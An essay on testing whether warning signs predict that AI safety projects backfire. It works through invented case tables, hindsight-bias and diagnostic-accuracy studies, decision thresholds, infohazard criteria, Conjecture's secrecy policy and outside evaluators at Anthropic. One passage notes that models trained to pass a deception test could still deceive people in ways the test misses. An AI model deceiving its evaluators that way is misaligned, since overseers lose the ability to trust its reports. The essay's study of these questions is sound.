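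The people who rate outcomes should have no stake in the answer, which rules out many of those who know the subject best. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, writes in *What just happened?* (2026), a history of how alignment researchers advanced AI capabilities, that he found he had once downvoted an early post in the debate about criticising AI companies. He thinks he did it because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

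### Forty invented cases

Suppose raters have worked through 40 actions. The outcome raters judged that five reversed. The sign had flagged four of those five and 21 of the other 35.

| | Judged to have reversed | Judged not to have reversed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 21 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| Total | 5 | 35 | 40 |

The hit rate is 4 in 5, or 80%, and the false-alarm rate is 21 in 35, or 60%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.33. Precision is 4 in 25, or 16%, compared with a base rate of 12.5%.

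With only five reversals, the 80% hit rate is very uncertain. The textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval gives a range of 45% to 115%, but a hit rate can't exceed 100%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that this formula is unreliable even where people assume it is safe. The Wilson interval is one of two methods they recommend for small samples. For 4 hits in 5, it runs from about 38% to 96%, so the sign might miss most reversals or catch nearly all of them. The false-alarm rate is less uncertain because it is based on 35 cases, and its interval is 44% to 74%.

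More cases would narrow the estimate, but it would take about 60 reversals to get an interval of 68% to 88% around a hit rate of 80%. If one action in eight reverses, that means rating about 480 actions.

The result also depends on a few disputed judgements. If a second group of raters decides that two of the four flagged reversals weren't reversals, the hit rate becomes 2 in 3, with an interval from 21% to 94%. The false-alarm rate rises to 23 in 37, or 62%, and the likelihood ratio falls to 1.07. Disagreement about only two of the 40 cases therefore changes the sign from weak evidence to almost no evidence.

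This is why the fourth step uses probabilities. Raters who have to answer yes or no will hide their doubts, but a rater who gives an action a 30% chance of having reversed adds 0.3 to the count of reversals and 0.7 to the count of non-reversals. Suppose the raters gave the four flagged reversals probabilities of 90%, 90%, 60% and 60%, the missed reversal 80%, each of the 21 false alarms 10%, and each of the other 14 actions 5%. These add up to 5.1 flagged reversals and 1.5 unflagged ones, so the hit rate is 5.1 out of 6.6, or 77%.

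That is close to the first answer, but 2.1 of the 5.1 flagged reversals come from the 21 actions that probably didn't reverse. If the raters wrote 10% only because 1% felt arrogant, those actions should contribute about 0.2 reversals instead of 2.1. The outcome raters would need practice using small probabilities, and anyone who publishes a hit rate should show how it changes when the doubtful cases are counted as reversals and when they aren't.

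### Hindsight bias

Once people know that something went wrong, they tend to think it was always likely. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this with 76 Stanford students and an invented dispute about a drawbridge. A city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge in winter, when debris might catch under it and cause a flood. A flood would do $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth hiring only if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year.

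Of 25 students who heard the evidence at a planning meeting, before anything had happened, 6 (24%) wanted to hire an operator. Another 51 heard almost the same evidence at a trial, after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. Of these, 29 (57%) thought the city should have hired one, even though they had been told to consider only what the city could have known when it decided.

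A judge in the recording told roughly half of the trial group to beware of hindsight and to think of other ways things might have gone. The warning made no difference, since 56% of those who heard it found against the city, compared with 58% of the others. Asking raters to ignore what they know about OpenAI might be just as ineffective.

A problem more specific to warning signs is that people judge an outcome to have been more likely once they are told it happened. In an experiment first published in 1975 and reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), students read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Students falsely told that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those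 who didn't know the result.

The students also rated how much each fact in the story had mattered, on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 5.8 in a group that believed the British had won and 4.1 in a group that believed they had lost. So knowing the outcome changes which details seem important, and a rater who knows that a project ended badly will probably find more warning signs in its original proposal.

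The evidence for Fischhoff's results is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated experiments, records one successful replication, with 890 people, and two failures. But *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports a similar effect in a more recent experiment, where people gave the actual outcome a probability of 61% under hindsight instructions and 50% under foresight instructions. People who first answered in hindsight lowered their estimates when given the foresight instructions, so well-worded instructions may help more than the judge's did in Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment.

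Hiding the outcomes from the raters is safer. This is easy for an obscure grant from 2019 but nearly impossible for RLHF, because anyone who understands the proposal has used the result. The organisers could remove names, recruit raters from other fields, and ask them at the end whether they recognised each project. They could then calculate the rates with and without the recognised cases.

### When the flag influences the verdict

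Knowing which projects were flagged can bias the outcome raters in the same way. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021), a doctor who knows that a patient's first test was positive may search the second, more reliable test harder for signs of disease. A rater who knows that someone warned a project could speed up AI will probably search harder for evidence that it did.

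Keeping the flags secret doesn't prevent bias if the outcome raters use the warning sign themselves. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of whether scans can show that a shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain, has stopped working. The study counted a shunt as broken if surgeons decided to replace it, but the surgeons had looked at the scans before deciding. The scans were therefore partly compared with themselves, which makes them look more accurate than they are.

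This could easily happen in AI safety. Some raters might flag RLHF because it could make AI more powerful, and others might then conclude that it reversed because it did. The sign would appear to have predicted a reversal, but nobody would have weighed the gain in safety. To avoid this, the outcome raters should have to list the benefits and harms separately, then say what they think would have happened without the action.

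### Notorious cases

People who compile examples from memory will remember disasters and forget ordinary projects. The same thing happens in medicine when researchers pick which patients to include. Pavlou and colleagues cite an emergency-room study that enrolled every eligible patient in turn and found that an ultrasound test detected 70% of blood clots in the leg. Other studies, which didn't enroll patients in turn, reported 100%, perhaps because they left out patients who were hard to scan or whose results were ambiguous. Across 31 reviews of many kinds of test, studies that picked their patients overstated accuracy by about 50%.

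Notorious reversals probably had the most obvious warning signs. A sign that catches 80% of them may catch a much smaller share of little-known ones, such as a training course whose graduates mostly went on to speed up AI. Using every action on the list, or a random sample of them, avoids this bias as long as researchers don't add a favourite example afterwards.

Documents also have to stay in the sample when raters can't decide whether they show the sign, because dropping them would leave only the easy cases. Pavlou and colleagues recommend showing unclear results in a separate row and counting them against the test when calculating its accuracy. An unclear flag would then count as a miss if the action reversed and as a false alarm if it didn't.

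### Missing outcomes

When people heed a warning and drop a project, its outcome is never observed, which can make both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate look lower than they are. Suppose 10 of 110 proposed projects would backfire, and a sign flags 8 of those 10 and 60 of the other 100. If funders drop half of the flagged projects in each group, the projects that go ahead include 4 flagged ones that backfire and the 2 that the sign missed. The hit rate would then appear to be 67% instead of 80%, and the false-alarm rate 43% instead of 60%.

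The list should therefore include rejected proposals, if funders will share them. Sometimes another group did much the same work a rejected proposal described, and its results are a rough substitute for the missing outcome. Otherwise the outcome raters can only estimate what would have happened, and those estimates should go in a separate calculation.

Other outcomes are missing because nobody looked. Doctors biopsy men for prostate cancer mainly when a blood test is above some threshold, so they know little about how many men below the threshold have cancer. Similarly, hardly anyone investigates a safety project that nobody suspected. In the 40-case example, suppose three of the 14 unflagged actions that seemed fine had in fact reversed without anyone noticing. The hit rate would be 4 in 8, or 50%, and the false-alarm rate 21 in 32, or 66%. A flag would then be slight evidence against a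 reversal, because flags would be less common among reversals than among other actions.

Statisticians have ways of correcting for outcomes that nobody checked, but these are inadequate when there are few missed reversals (*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives*). The 40-case example has only one. There is no good substitute for investigating some unflagged actions as thoroughly as the flagged ones.

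Even a thorough investigation may find little. *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?*, which draws on interviews with people in the field, includes the complaint that much AI safety research lacks the feedback loops of ordinary science. Sempere at first took it as a sign of failure when he found no results online for a grant, but when he followed up on some of these grants, he learned that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. So cases with no information need their own category, and the organisers should contact the people involved before putting a case in it.

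### Cases that rise and fall together

The Wilson interval assumes that cases are independent, but many of the best-known cases in AI safety involve the same few people and companies. According to Ngo, ChatGPT inherited much of its code from WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model search the web, and used methods from the company's work on RLHF. Someone who decides that ChatGPT made the world more dangerous will probably mark both WebGPT and the RLHF work as reversals from that one judgment.

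If all four flagged reversals in the 40-case example came from one such chain, counting them as one would be fairer. The hit rate would then be 1 in 2, with an interval from 9% to 91%. The organisers should group related cases before anyone rates them, and report how many separate groups the reversals come from.

### Signs invented to fit the cases

A warning sign that fits five past reversals is easy to find by chance. If 20 worthless signs each flag actions at random, with a probability of one half per action, any one of them has a 1 in 32 chance of flagging all five reversals. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 47%, and whoever finds it will report a hit rate of 100%.

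Testing warning signs on the cases that inspired them can make the signs look more reliable than they are. Schmied's list of dangers mentions RLHF and the founding of three AI companies as past examples, so testing the list's signs on those cases would mainly show that he had them in mind when he wrote it. Similarly, medical researchers make a test look better than it is when they choose the threshold for a positive result after seeing the data, especially in small studies.

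The remedy is to develop the signs on one set of cases and test them on another. There are only a handful of reversals, so splitting them leaves very few in each set, but testing a sign on even three new cases gives it a chance to fail. The wording of each sign also has to be settled before testing. "Could speed up AI" and "is likely to speed up AI by more than a month" are different signs, and someone who can switch between them after seeing the results can get almost any hit rate.

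### Changing conditions

A hit rate from 2019 may not hold in 2026. When few people believed that powerful AI was possible, a paper that persuaded others might have brought it much closer. Now that companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, one more persuasive paper probably matters less. But a safety method that a company adopts today reaches far more users. Sempere added a similar caution after commenters told him that the Long-Term Future Fund of 2018 was very different from the fund of 2021.

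A sign can also be more reliable for some kinds of action than for others. One review that Pavlou and colleagues cite found that MRI scans were about 14 times as accurate at detecting ruptured breast implants in studies of women with symptoms as in studies of women without them. Similarly, a sign that works for research at large companies might be useless for small grants. The organisers should report separate rates for each period and type of action when there are enough cases, and give the most weight to recent cases.

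Recent actions have had less time to go wrong, so every case needs the same follow-up period. If an action from 2019 gets seven years of follow-up and one from 2025 gets one year, the older action will look more dangerous just because it was followed for longer.

### Why sampling reversals separately can't give precision

Since reversals seem to be rare, it would be convenient to collect 50 actions known to have reversed and 50 known not to have, then check each for the sign. If the groups are representative, this sample can be used to estimate the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, because each is calculated within one group. At the rates in the example, the sign would appear in 40 of the 50 reversals and 30 of the 50 other actions.

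A sample with equal numbers of actions that reversed and actions that didn't can't be used on its own to estimate precision, the share of flagged actions that reverse. In this sample, 40 of the 70 flagged actions reversed, or 57%, but that figure depends on the equal split. If 12.5% of all actions reverse, the true precision is 16%, and if 30% do, it is 36%. The sample can't be used to determine which base rate is right.

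Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, showed how to recover precision when the sample comes from a complete list. They had records of 1,295 patients with suspected blood clots, 289 of whom had clots. A blood test was positive for 271 of those 289 and for 621 of the other 1,006, so its precision was 30%. They then kept all 289 patients with clots but only 289 of those without, chosen at random. About 178 of the second group tested positive, so the precision in this sample was 60%. Because they knew the sample included only 29% of the patients without clots, they could multiply the 178 by 3.48, which returned the precision to 30%.

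This method saves money when the test is expensive because fewer patients need testing, but it still requires knowing who has the disease. In AI safety, checking a document for a warning sign takes about an hour, while working out whether the action backfired could take weeks. It makes more sense to check every case on the list for the sign, then investigate the outcomes of a random sample of cases with the sign and another of cases without it.

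For example, suppose raters check 400 grants and flag 250. The organisers pick 50 flagged and 50 unflagged grants at random and investigate them thoroughly. They find that 8 of the flagged grants and 3 of the unflagged ones reversed, so the precision is 16%. Scaling up to the whole list gives 40 flagged reversals (16% of 250) and 9 unflagged ones (6% of 150), so the hit rate is 40 in 49, or 82%. Of the 351 grants that didn't reverse, 210 were flagged, so the false-alarm rate is 60%. This takes 100 investigations instead of 400, but the hit rate would still be uncertain because the sample contains so few reversals.

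### Eleven real cases

It would be sensible to check whether raters can agree about a few real cases before spending money on 400 grants. The table gives a possible pilot set, with a rough verdict on each case. Two of the cases are the grants whose assessments Sempere published. Several of the disputes come from Ngo's history and from the comments on the first essay in his *What just happened?* series.

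| Action | Did it reverse? | Why the outcome is agreed or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Founding of OpenAI, 2015 | Disputed | Commenters on Ngo's first essay disagree about whether safety-minded people should have helped to build such systems at all. |
| RLHF, from 2017 | Disputed | Christiano thinks ChatGPT could have done as well without it. Ngo cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred a small model trained with it to one over 100 times larger trained without it. |
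| MIRI's secrecy, from 2018 | Disputed | Outsiders can't read the research that MIRI withheld. |
| Withholding GPT-2, 2019 | Probably not | The delay seems to have done little harm, and perhaps little good. |
| Grant for Robert Miles's videos on AI alignment, 2019 | Probably not | Sempere rated it more successful than expected. The next nine videos averaged 107,000 views. |
| Grant for a community centre in Moscow, 2019 | Probably not | Its organiser told Sempere that the money kept it open until it could support itself. |
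| Scaling up to GPT-3, 2020 | Disputed | Ngo writes that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, defended it partly as a help to alignment research, but believes that Christiano opposed it. |
| WebGPT, 2021 | Disputed | A model that can look things up may be more honest, but Ngo calls WebGPT the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. |
| Founding of Anthropic, 2021 | Disputed | One commenter credits it with alignment work that a less worried company wouldn't have done. Others blame it for speeding up AI. |
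| Open letter calling for a six-month pause, 2023 | Disputed | No leading company paused, and people in the field disagree about whether campaigning for a pause helps. |
| Voluntary scaling policies, from 2023 | Disputed | Several companies adopted weak versions and Anthropic later loosened its own, but the policies may have failed without raising the risk. |

Three of the eleven cases have a fairly clear outcome, and all three are probably non-reversals. The other eight are disputed. Using only the clear cases, the hit rate would be zero divided by zero, because there are no reversals to count. The base rate of reversals ranges from 0% to 73%, depending on how many of the disputed cases are counted as reversals.

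Even the clear cases leave some doubt. Sempere wrote that the value of Miles's videos depends on whether they lead to new researchers, donors or some wider change, which is hard to measure. The videos might also have drawn some viewers into building more powerful AI, but there is no need to call the outcome disputed without some evidence that they did.

Nine of the eleven cases were included because they are well known, which breaks the first rule of the procedure, so the set could not produce a trustworthy hit rate even if raters agreed on every case. It is useful for finding where raters disagree, which seems to happen in at least three places.

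Raters would have to decide whether each case belongs on the list, since a sign reversal has to start as an attempt to reduce a risk. When Sam Altman proposed OpenAI to Elon Musk, he wrote that if someone was going to develop AI anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Ngo treats this as an example of the mistakes that worried people make when they think a bad outcome is inevitable. A commenter on his first essay replied that Altman had simply seen a chance to gain power. If the commenter is right, the founding of OpenAI may have been harmful but was not a sign reversal, at least on Altman's part. Its other founders and supporters may have had different motives, so raters would need a rule for cases with mixed motives.

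Raters also have to judge what would have happened otherwise. One commenter asked how alignment would compare with capabilities today if nobody had publicly worked on alignment. Another suggested that capabilities were much easier to advance, and that there may have been no available plan with a clearly better result. Ngo grants that some defences of speeding up AI can't be disproved, since people can always imagine a worse alternative. A study could at least require raters to describe their alternative in a sentence or two before they give a probability. That would show whether two raters who say 20% and 80% disagree about what the action did or about what would have happened without it.

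The third is the choice of outcome. Ngo is one of the field's harshest critics, yet he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because he doesn't trust anyone's reasoning, including his own, on that scale. He makes the narrower claim that alignment researchers said they would advance alignment faster than capabilities and did the opposite. Raters could score each case against that aim instead of against the total risk from AI. They would probably agree more often, because they could look at papers, products and investment. But an action that failed on this measure, by speeding up capabilities more than alignment, could still reduce the total risk, as Christiano argued about the overhang.

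### Forecasting cases in advance

Flagging actions now and tracking what happens to them would be a stronger test. Because the outcomes wouldn't be known yet, hindsight couldn't bias the raters, and nobody could adjust the warning signs to fit the results. A funder could also include every proposal it receives, famous or not.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) already does part of this. Staff who recommend a grant can attach predictions to it, and the form suggests checking the write-up for worries that could become predictions. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022, of which 743 had come due and been marked true or false. Its examples concern outcomes such as hiring, reaching a milestone or renewing the grant, and none concerns whether the grant would increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

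Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the prediction came true, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217. They were reasonably well calibrated, so things they called 60% likely, for instance, happened about 60% of the time. The exception was predictions above 90%, which came true only slightly more than half the time, though there were only eight of them.

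Researchers could use the same score to test whether a warning sign improves forecasts. In the 40-case example, a forecaster who ignores the sign and gives every action a 12.5% chance of reversing would score 0.109. One who knows the sign's precision and gives flagged actions a 16% chance and unflagged ones 7% would score slightly better, at 0.107. That improvement is too small to justify much argument about the sign.

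Two weaknesses in Open Philanthropy's system would matter more for predictions about backfire. The person who made a prediction usually also judged whether it came true, and few people will want to report that a grant they recommended did harm. Staff also left many predictions unscored after they came due, often until the grant was up for renewal. Having an outside judge score each prediction on a fixed date would address both problems.

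A warning can only be scored if it is worded precisely. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to score old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, and found that many were too vague to judge. "This benchmark could speed up AI" is also too vague. A checkable version would be "If we fund this benchmark, there is a 40% chance that at least two of the five largest AI developers will report using it to train their models by the end of 2028." Developers using the benchmark this way wouldn't prove that the work had backfired, but it is one of the steps by which it would backfire. If they don't, that worry was a false alarm.

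Forecasts don't show what would have happened without the grant. To estimate that for small projects of similar quality, a funder could choose among them by lottery and compare the winners with the losers. This would detect local harms, such as a course that makes its students less careful. It wouldn't detect a project that brought dangerous AI forward for everyone, because that would affect winners and losers alike. Raters would still have to judge what would have happened without such a project, but they would at least start from a written prediction rather than from memories of what people expected.

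## How strong should a warning be before it stops an action?

Whether a warning should stop an action depends on how likely the action is to reverse, how much good it would do if it worked, and how much harm it would do if it reversed. In the invented table of 100 actions, a flagged action had a 27% chance of reversing. Some people would call that an unacceptable risk and others would go ahead, and either could be right, depending on the possible good and harm.

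Let *p* be the probability of a reversal, *B* the benefit if the action works, and *H* the harm if it reverses. B and H are differences from what would happen if nobody acted, so doing nothing has a value of zero. The expected value of going ahead is:

(1 − p) × B − p × H

The action is worth taking when this is above zero, which means when:

p < B / (B + H)

If the harm (H) would be as large as the benefit (B), the threshold is 50% and the flagged action, with its 27% risk, should go ahead. If the harm would be three times as large, the threshold is 25% and the action should stop, though the decision is close because going ahead would lose only 0.09B on average. Two people who argue about whether 27% is too risky may therefore accept the same probability but have different estimates of H.

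The same calculation shows when a warning sign is worth looking for. Without checking for the sign, each action in the example has a 20% chance of reversing, so it is worth taking unless the harm (H) is more than 4 times the benefit (B). A flag lowers that limit to about 2.7 times, and the absence of a flag raises it to 16 times. The sign therefore makes no difference if the harm would be only twice the benefit, when people should go ahead either way, or 20 times the benefit, when they should stop either way. A sign that flags 90% of harmless actions is even less useful, because a flag can lower the limit only from 4 to 3.6.

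### What people learn by going ahead

People who go ahead may also learn something useful, such as whether this kind of warning is usually wrong. If they learn it however the action turns out, and it is worth *L*, the threshold rises to:

(B + L) / (B + H)

Suppose H is 3B and L is 0.2B. The threshold is then 1.2/4, or 30%, instead of 25%, so the flagged action, with its 27% risk, should go ahead. Any L above 0.09B would change the decision.

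L is easy to exaggerate, because anyone can say that a project will teach them a lot. They should have to name a later decision that the lesson could change. For example, suppose a group is considering two projects so similar that either both would reverse or neither would. Each has an expected value of −0.09B, so the group would normally do neither. But if it tries one and the project works, it can safely do the other and gain another B. The chance of this is 73%, so L is 0.73B. If the group has only a 30% chance of finding out in time how the first project went, L is 0.22B, which still justifies trying it. If nobody would find out for ten years, L is close to zero.

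### When the sum is unsafe

Under the formula, later gains can make up for a reversal. But a reversal that helped cause human extinction would wipe out those gains, including anything people had learned from the action. Small risks of this kind also add up. A 1% chance of an irreversible catastrophe may look acceptable for one project, but 100 independent projects with that risk have a 63% chance of causing at least one such catastrophe.

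When H is far larger than B, the answer also depends on probabilities that nobody can measure. If H is 10,000 times B, the threshold is about 0.01%. The action would be worth taking at a risk of 0.005% but not at 0.05%, and no study of past AI safety cases could distinguish between those two risks.

A good record with small risks is weak evidence that a large one is safe. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan argued that a few publications have most of the impact, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm shouldn't conclude that a major one is safe. Five is a small sample even when the results are of the same kind. If each had a 45% chance of doing harm, there would still be a 5% chance that none of them did.

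Stopping whenever a catastrophe is possible would return us to the strong precautionary principle, which doesn't work because doing nothing could also end in catastrophe. When there is a specific and believable route to irreversible harm, a better response is to ask someone outside the project to estimate the risk, and to look for a reversible version of the action. Publication can't be undone, so a group has a good reason to wait before publishing, provided the delay wouldn't do too much harm.

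### Adding a narrower check

A broad warning sign can still help a group choose which actions to examine more closely. Suppose the group applies a narrower check to the 66 flagged actions in the example. It keeps the flag on 15 of the 18 actions that would reverse and on 12 of the 48 that wouldn't. Precision rises from 27% to 56%, because 15 of the 27 actions still flagged would reverse, and the false-alarm rate falls from 60% to 15%. But the group has also cleared three actions that would reverse, so missed reversals rise from 2 to 5.

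Whether this is an improvement depends on H. The table gives the total value, in multiples of B, of the actions that go ahead under each of four policies. The totals hold if benefit and harm don't vary between actions and checking takes no time or resources.

| Policy | H = B | H = 3B | H = 14B | H = 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead with all 100 | 60 | 20 | −200 | −320 |
| Stop the 66 that the broad sign flags | 30 | 26 | 4 | −8 |
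| Stop only the 27 that are still flagged after the narrow check | 63 | 53 | −2 | −32 |
| Stop all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the harm equals the benefit, acting on the broad sign is worse than ignoring it, because the group gives up 48 good actions to avoid 18 bad ones. Adding the narrow check makes the flags worth acting on. When the harm is three times the benefit, using both checks is worth twice as much as using the broad one alone. The broad sign alone works better only when the harm is between 12 and 16 times the benefit. Above 16 times, the group should stop every action.

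The narrow check has to bring in new information, because if the same people just ask themselves a similar question again, they will probably repeat their mistakes. Answering "Could this idea speed up AI?" takes a minute. Searching the literature and running a small experiment might take a week, but this work could reveal that the idea is ten years old.

### Four conditions for an infohazard

The alignment researcher who turned against secrecy in 2023 proposed a very narrow check. People should call an idea an infohazard only when they have strong empirical evidence for all of the following:

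- The idea advances AI capabilities substantially, by more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.
- It works on real machine learning systems at scale.
- People in machine learning don't already know about it.
- It is purely about capabilities and has no implications for safety.

Requiring all four conditions would prevent most false alarms. Suppose each condition holds for 80% of dangerous ideas and 30% of harmless ones, and the conditions are independent within each group. Then 41% of the dangerous ideas and fewer than 1% of the harmless ones would meet all four. Meeting all four would be very strong evidence of danger, with a likelihood ratio of about 50, but the test would miss 59% of the dangerous ideas.

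The test's most obvious gap is untested ideas. A small safety group can rarely afford to try an idea at scale, so an extremely dangerous idea might never meet the second condition. The fourth condition excludes anything useful for both safety and capabilities, so the test could not have flagged RLHF, however much it sped up AI, because RLHF was also a safety method. The test also doesn't cover information that is dangerous for other reasons, such as a way to remove a model's safeguards.

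The researcher said the conditions weren't absolute and advised common sense. The conditions work best as a standard for keeping something secret permanently and are too strict for pausing to think.

### Weighing each project

Hobbhahn and Chan proposed judging each project separately, by comparing how much it would help alignment with how much it would help capabilities, and using the result to decide who should see the work. A researcher might send a risky finding only to a few trusted people, post a safer one on a forum for alignment researchers, and release others as public preprints or conference papers.

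They also suggested which results are likely to be risky. A basic insight into how neural networks work is the riskiest kind because it could lead to a new design. Probing, in which researchers train a simple program to detect what a network is representing, is less risky. Another example of something already known carries very little risk. These distinctions would have prompted a discussion of the induction heads research that inspired H3. The four conditions would have let that research through because it also helped people understand models.

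The method depends on people's estimates, and the people who know a project best usually want to publish it. Hobbhahn and Chan listed career benefits among the reasons to publish. They also expected interpretability research to become more useful for capabilities as it became more useful for alignment, so a wrong estimate does the most harm when the work is most useful. Suppose one paper is expected to save alignment researchers two weeks and capabilities researchers one week, while another is expected to save them two years and one year. If both papers save capabilities researchers three times as much as expected, the first puts alignment one week behind and the second puts it one year behind.

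The comparison would also leave out a danger that affects neither side's speed. If researchers publish a good test for deception in AI models, companies might train their models to pass it, and the models could still deceive people in ways the test doesn't cover. Hobbhahn and Chan noted this risk and wanted to keep some tests in reserve, but considered it much less important than the risk of speeding up capabilities.

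Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought "do no harm" was an unrealistically high standard. He preferred to ask whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities without improving anyone's understanding of models. He thought tracing indirect effects, such as drawing people into the field, was too hard and too paralysing. His question is quick to answer, but it wouldn't flag a basic insight that other people later build on. Stephen Casper, another researcher, argued that work too risky to publish is often not worth doing. Skipping such work avoids having to keep it secret, but researchers may not know what they will find until they have done it.

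The advice that beginners not worry much about a first project without a mentor makes sense because such projects rarely matter. If one in 10,000 contains a dangerous idea, a warning sign with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises the risk to only about one in 2,000. A beginner who still has a specific worry can ask someone more experienced, as Hobbhahn and Chan suggested.

### Conjecture's three levels of secrecy

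Some responses to a warning let the work continue but limit who hears about it. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published a detailed policy of this kind in 2022. Its chief executive, Connor Leahy, was the Munich student who had held back his copy of GPT-2.

Under the policy, Conjecture classified every project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project. Members could discuss a private project within certain groups, such as Conjecture and one other organisation. Anyone could hear about a public project. The policy covered only information that might speed up powerful AI. For example, Conjecture might be interested in a published method for training networks faster. Even revealing that interest counted as a possible infohazard, because it might draw attention to the method. The four conditions would not cover that case, since people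 in the field already know the method.

Conjecture used a calculation to explain why lists are needed. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is only 21%. For a project with five people, it is 77%. This is a good answer to the researcher behind the four conditions, who asked why an alignment organisation would hire people it didn't trust. An organisation can trust each of 30 people and still expect a leak. But the harm from a leak also depends on what leaks, and if only one secret in ten is dangerous, most leaks will do no harm.

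By default, a new project that might "conceivably" advance capabilities started as secret, and Leahy had to justify refusing anyone's request for secrecy. Making a project less secret was much harder, so a false alarm could last a long time. Everyone on a secret project, along with Leahy, had to agree before it became private. Before it became public, everyone had to agree again and a strong majority of trusted outsiders had to approve. If each of five members would independently agree to release a harmless result 90% of the time, all five would agree only 59% of the time, and the outsiders would still have to approve.

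In an example for employees, though, Conjecture allowed them to discuss an idea freely if it would help alignment and was unlikely to advance capabilities. This is more sensible than the word "conceivably" suggests, and closer to weighing the two effects. The company also planned to review the policy every quarter. It expected secrecy to be stressful, since most employees socialised mainly with colleagues and would want to talk about their work. It also recognised that stressed people were more likely to leak, and considered not assigning anyone only to secret projects.

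*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, by two anonymous members of the AI safety community, called Conjecture's policy fairly standard and compared it to practices at hedge funds. But it objected that only Leahy could see everything, so employees might not be able to judge the company's strategy or tell whether their employer was adding to the danger. Outsiders couldn't judge Conjecture's main research plan either, because the company withheld the details. It suggested sharing them with a small group of trusted researchers.

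Conjecture hoped that other organisations would adopt similar policies. According to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, many people expressed support but no other organisation publicly committed to one. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns about the risk of extinction from superintelligence. Start-ups close for many reasons, so this is weak evidence about the policy. The company held its reviews internally, and outsiders don't know how many of its secrets were worth keeping.

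The researcher who proposed the four conditions may have seen the policy in use, since *Intellectual Progress in 2025* (2026) mentions that they joined Conjecture and worked on interpretability. But the researcher didn't name any organisation when complaining about secrecy.

### Trusted groups and delays

A group of trusted people from several organisations could give feedback that a single company can't, but it is hard to get enough of their time. Suppose 20 research groups each send one idea a week to five reviewers, and each review takes four hours. If all five reviewers read every idea, each of them needs 80 hours a week. If only one reviewer reads each idea, each needs 16 hours a week, but the decision on each idea then rests on one person's judgement.

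Several reviewers are also less useful if they think alike. If each has a 20% chance of overlooking a danger and they make mistakes independently, three reviewers will all overlook it less than 1% of the time, but if they share the same blind spot, this rises to 20%. They can share false alarms too. Alignment researchers who read the same forums may all be frightened by an idea that an engineer at an AI company would recognise as a failed experiment from 2019, so it would help to include at least one such engineer.

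It is also unclear how such a group would work in practice. In the comments on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, someone recommended keeping interpretability research within a "local cluster". When another reader asked how this would work across several organisations, the commenter could only suggest keeping it within one research group. A third reader quoted an argument that interpretability tools, like other software, improve because thousands of people use and complain about them.

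A delay keeps open the option of publishing. Consider the flagged action with a 27% risk of reversing and a harm of 3B if it does. Suppose the group waits six months, which reduces the benefit by a tenth, and has a 50% chance of finding out in that time whether the action would reverse. If it goes ahead only after learning that the action is safe, the expected value of waiting is 0.5 × 0.73 × 0.9B, or about 0.33B. Waiting is the best choice, since stopping has a value of zero and going ahead immediately has an expected loss of 0.09B.

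The delay is worthwhile only if someone uses the time to learn more. The group should therefore write down what it wants to find out, who will do the work, and what happens if there is still no answer by the review date. Without that last rule, people can keep postponing the date until a temporary delay becomes permanent secrecy.

### Outside evaluators with inside access

Large companies can afford a more thorough check. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to that of its own employees. The team's six members have workspace, company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish some safety-relevant material because it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. METR can examine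 this material and publish its conclusions. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto them, although it could have vetoed the earlier review of its risk report.

Evaluators need more than access. Anthropic wants them to be experts who don't own shares in the company they evaluate. Irene Solaiman said that expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes. She led the 2019 report on the release of GPT-2 and is now policy chief at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Even experts with good access may not reach a clear answer. In its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

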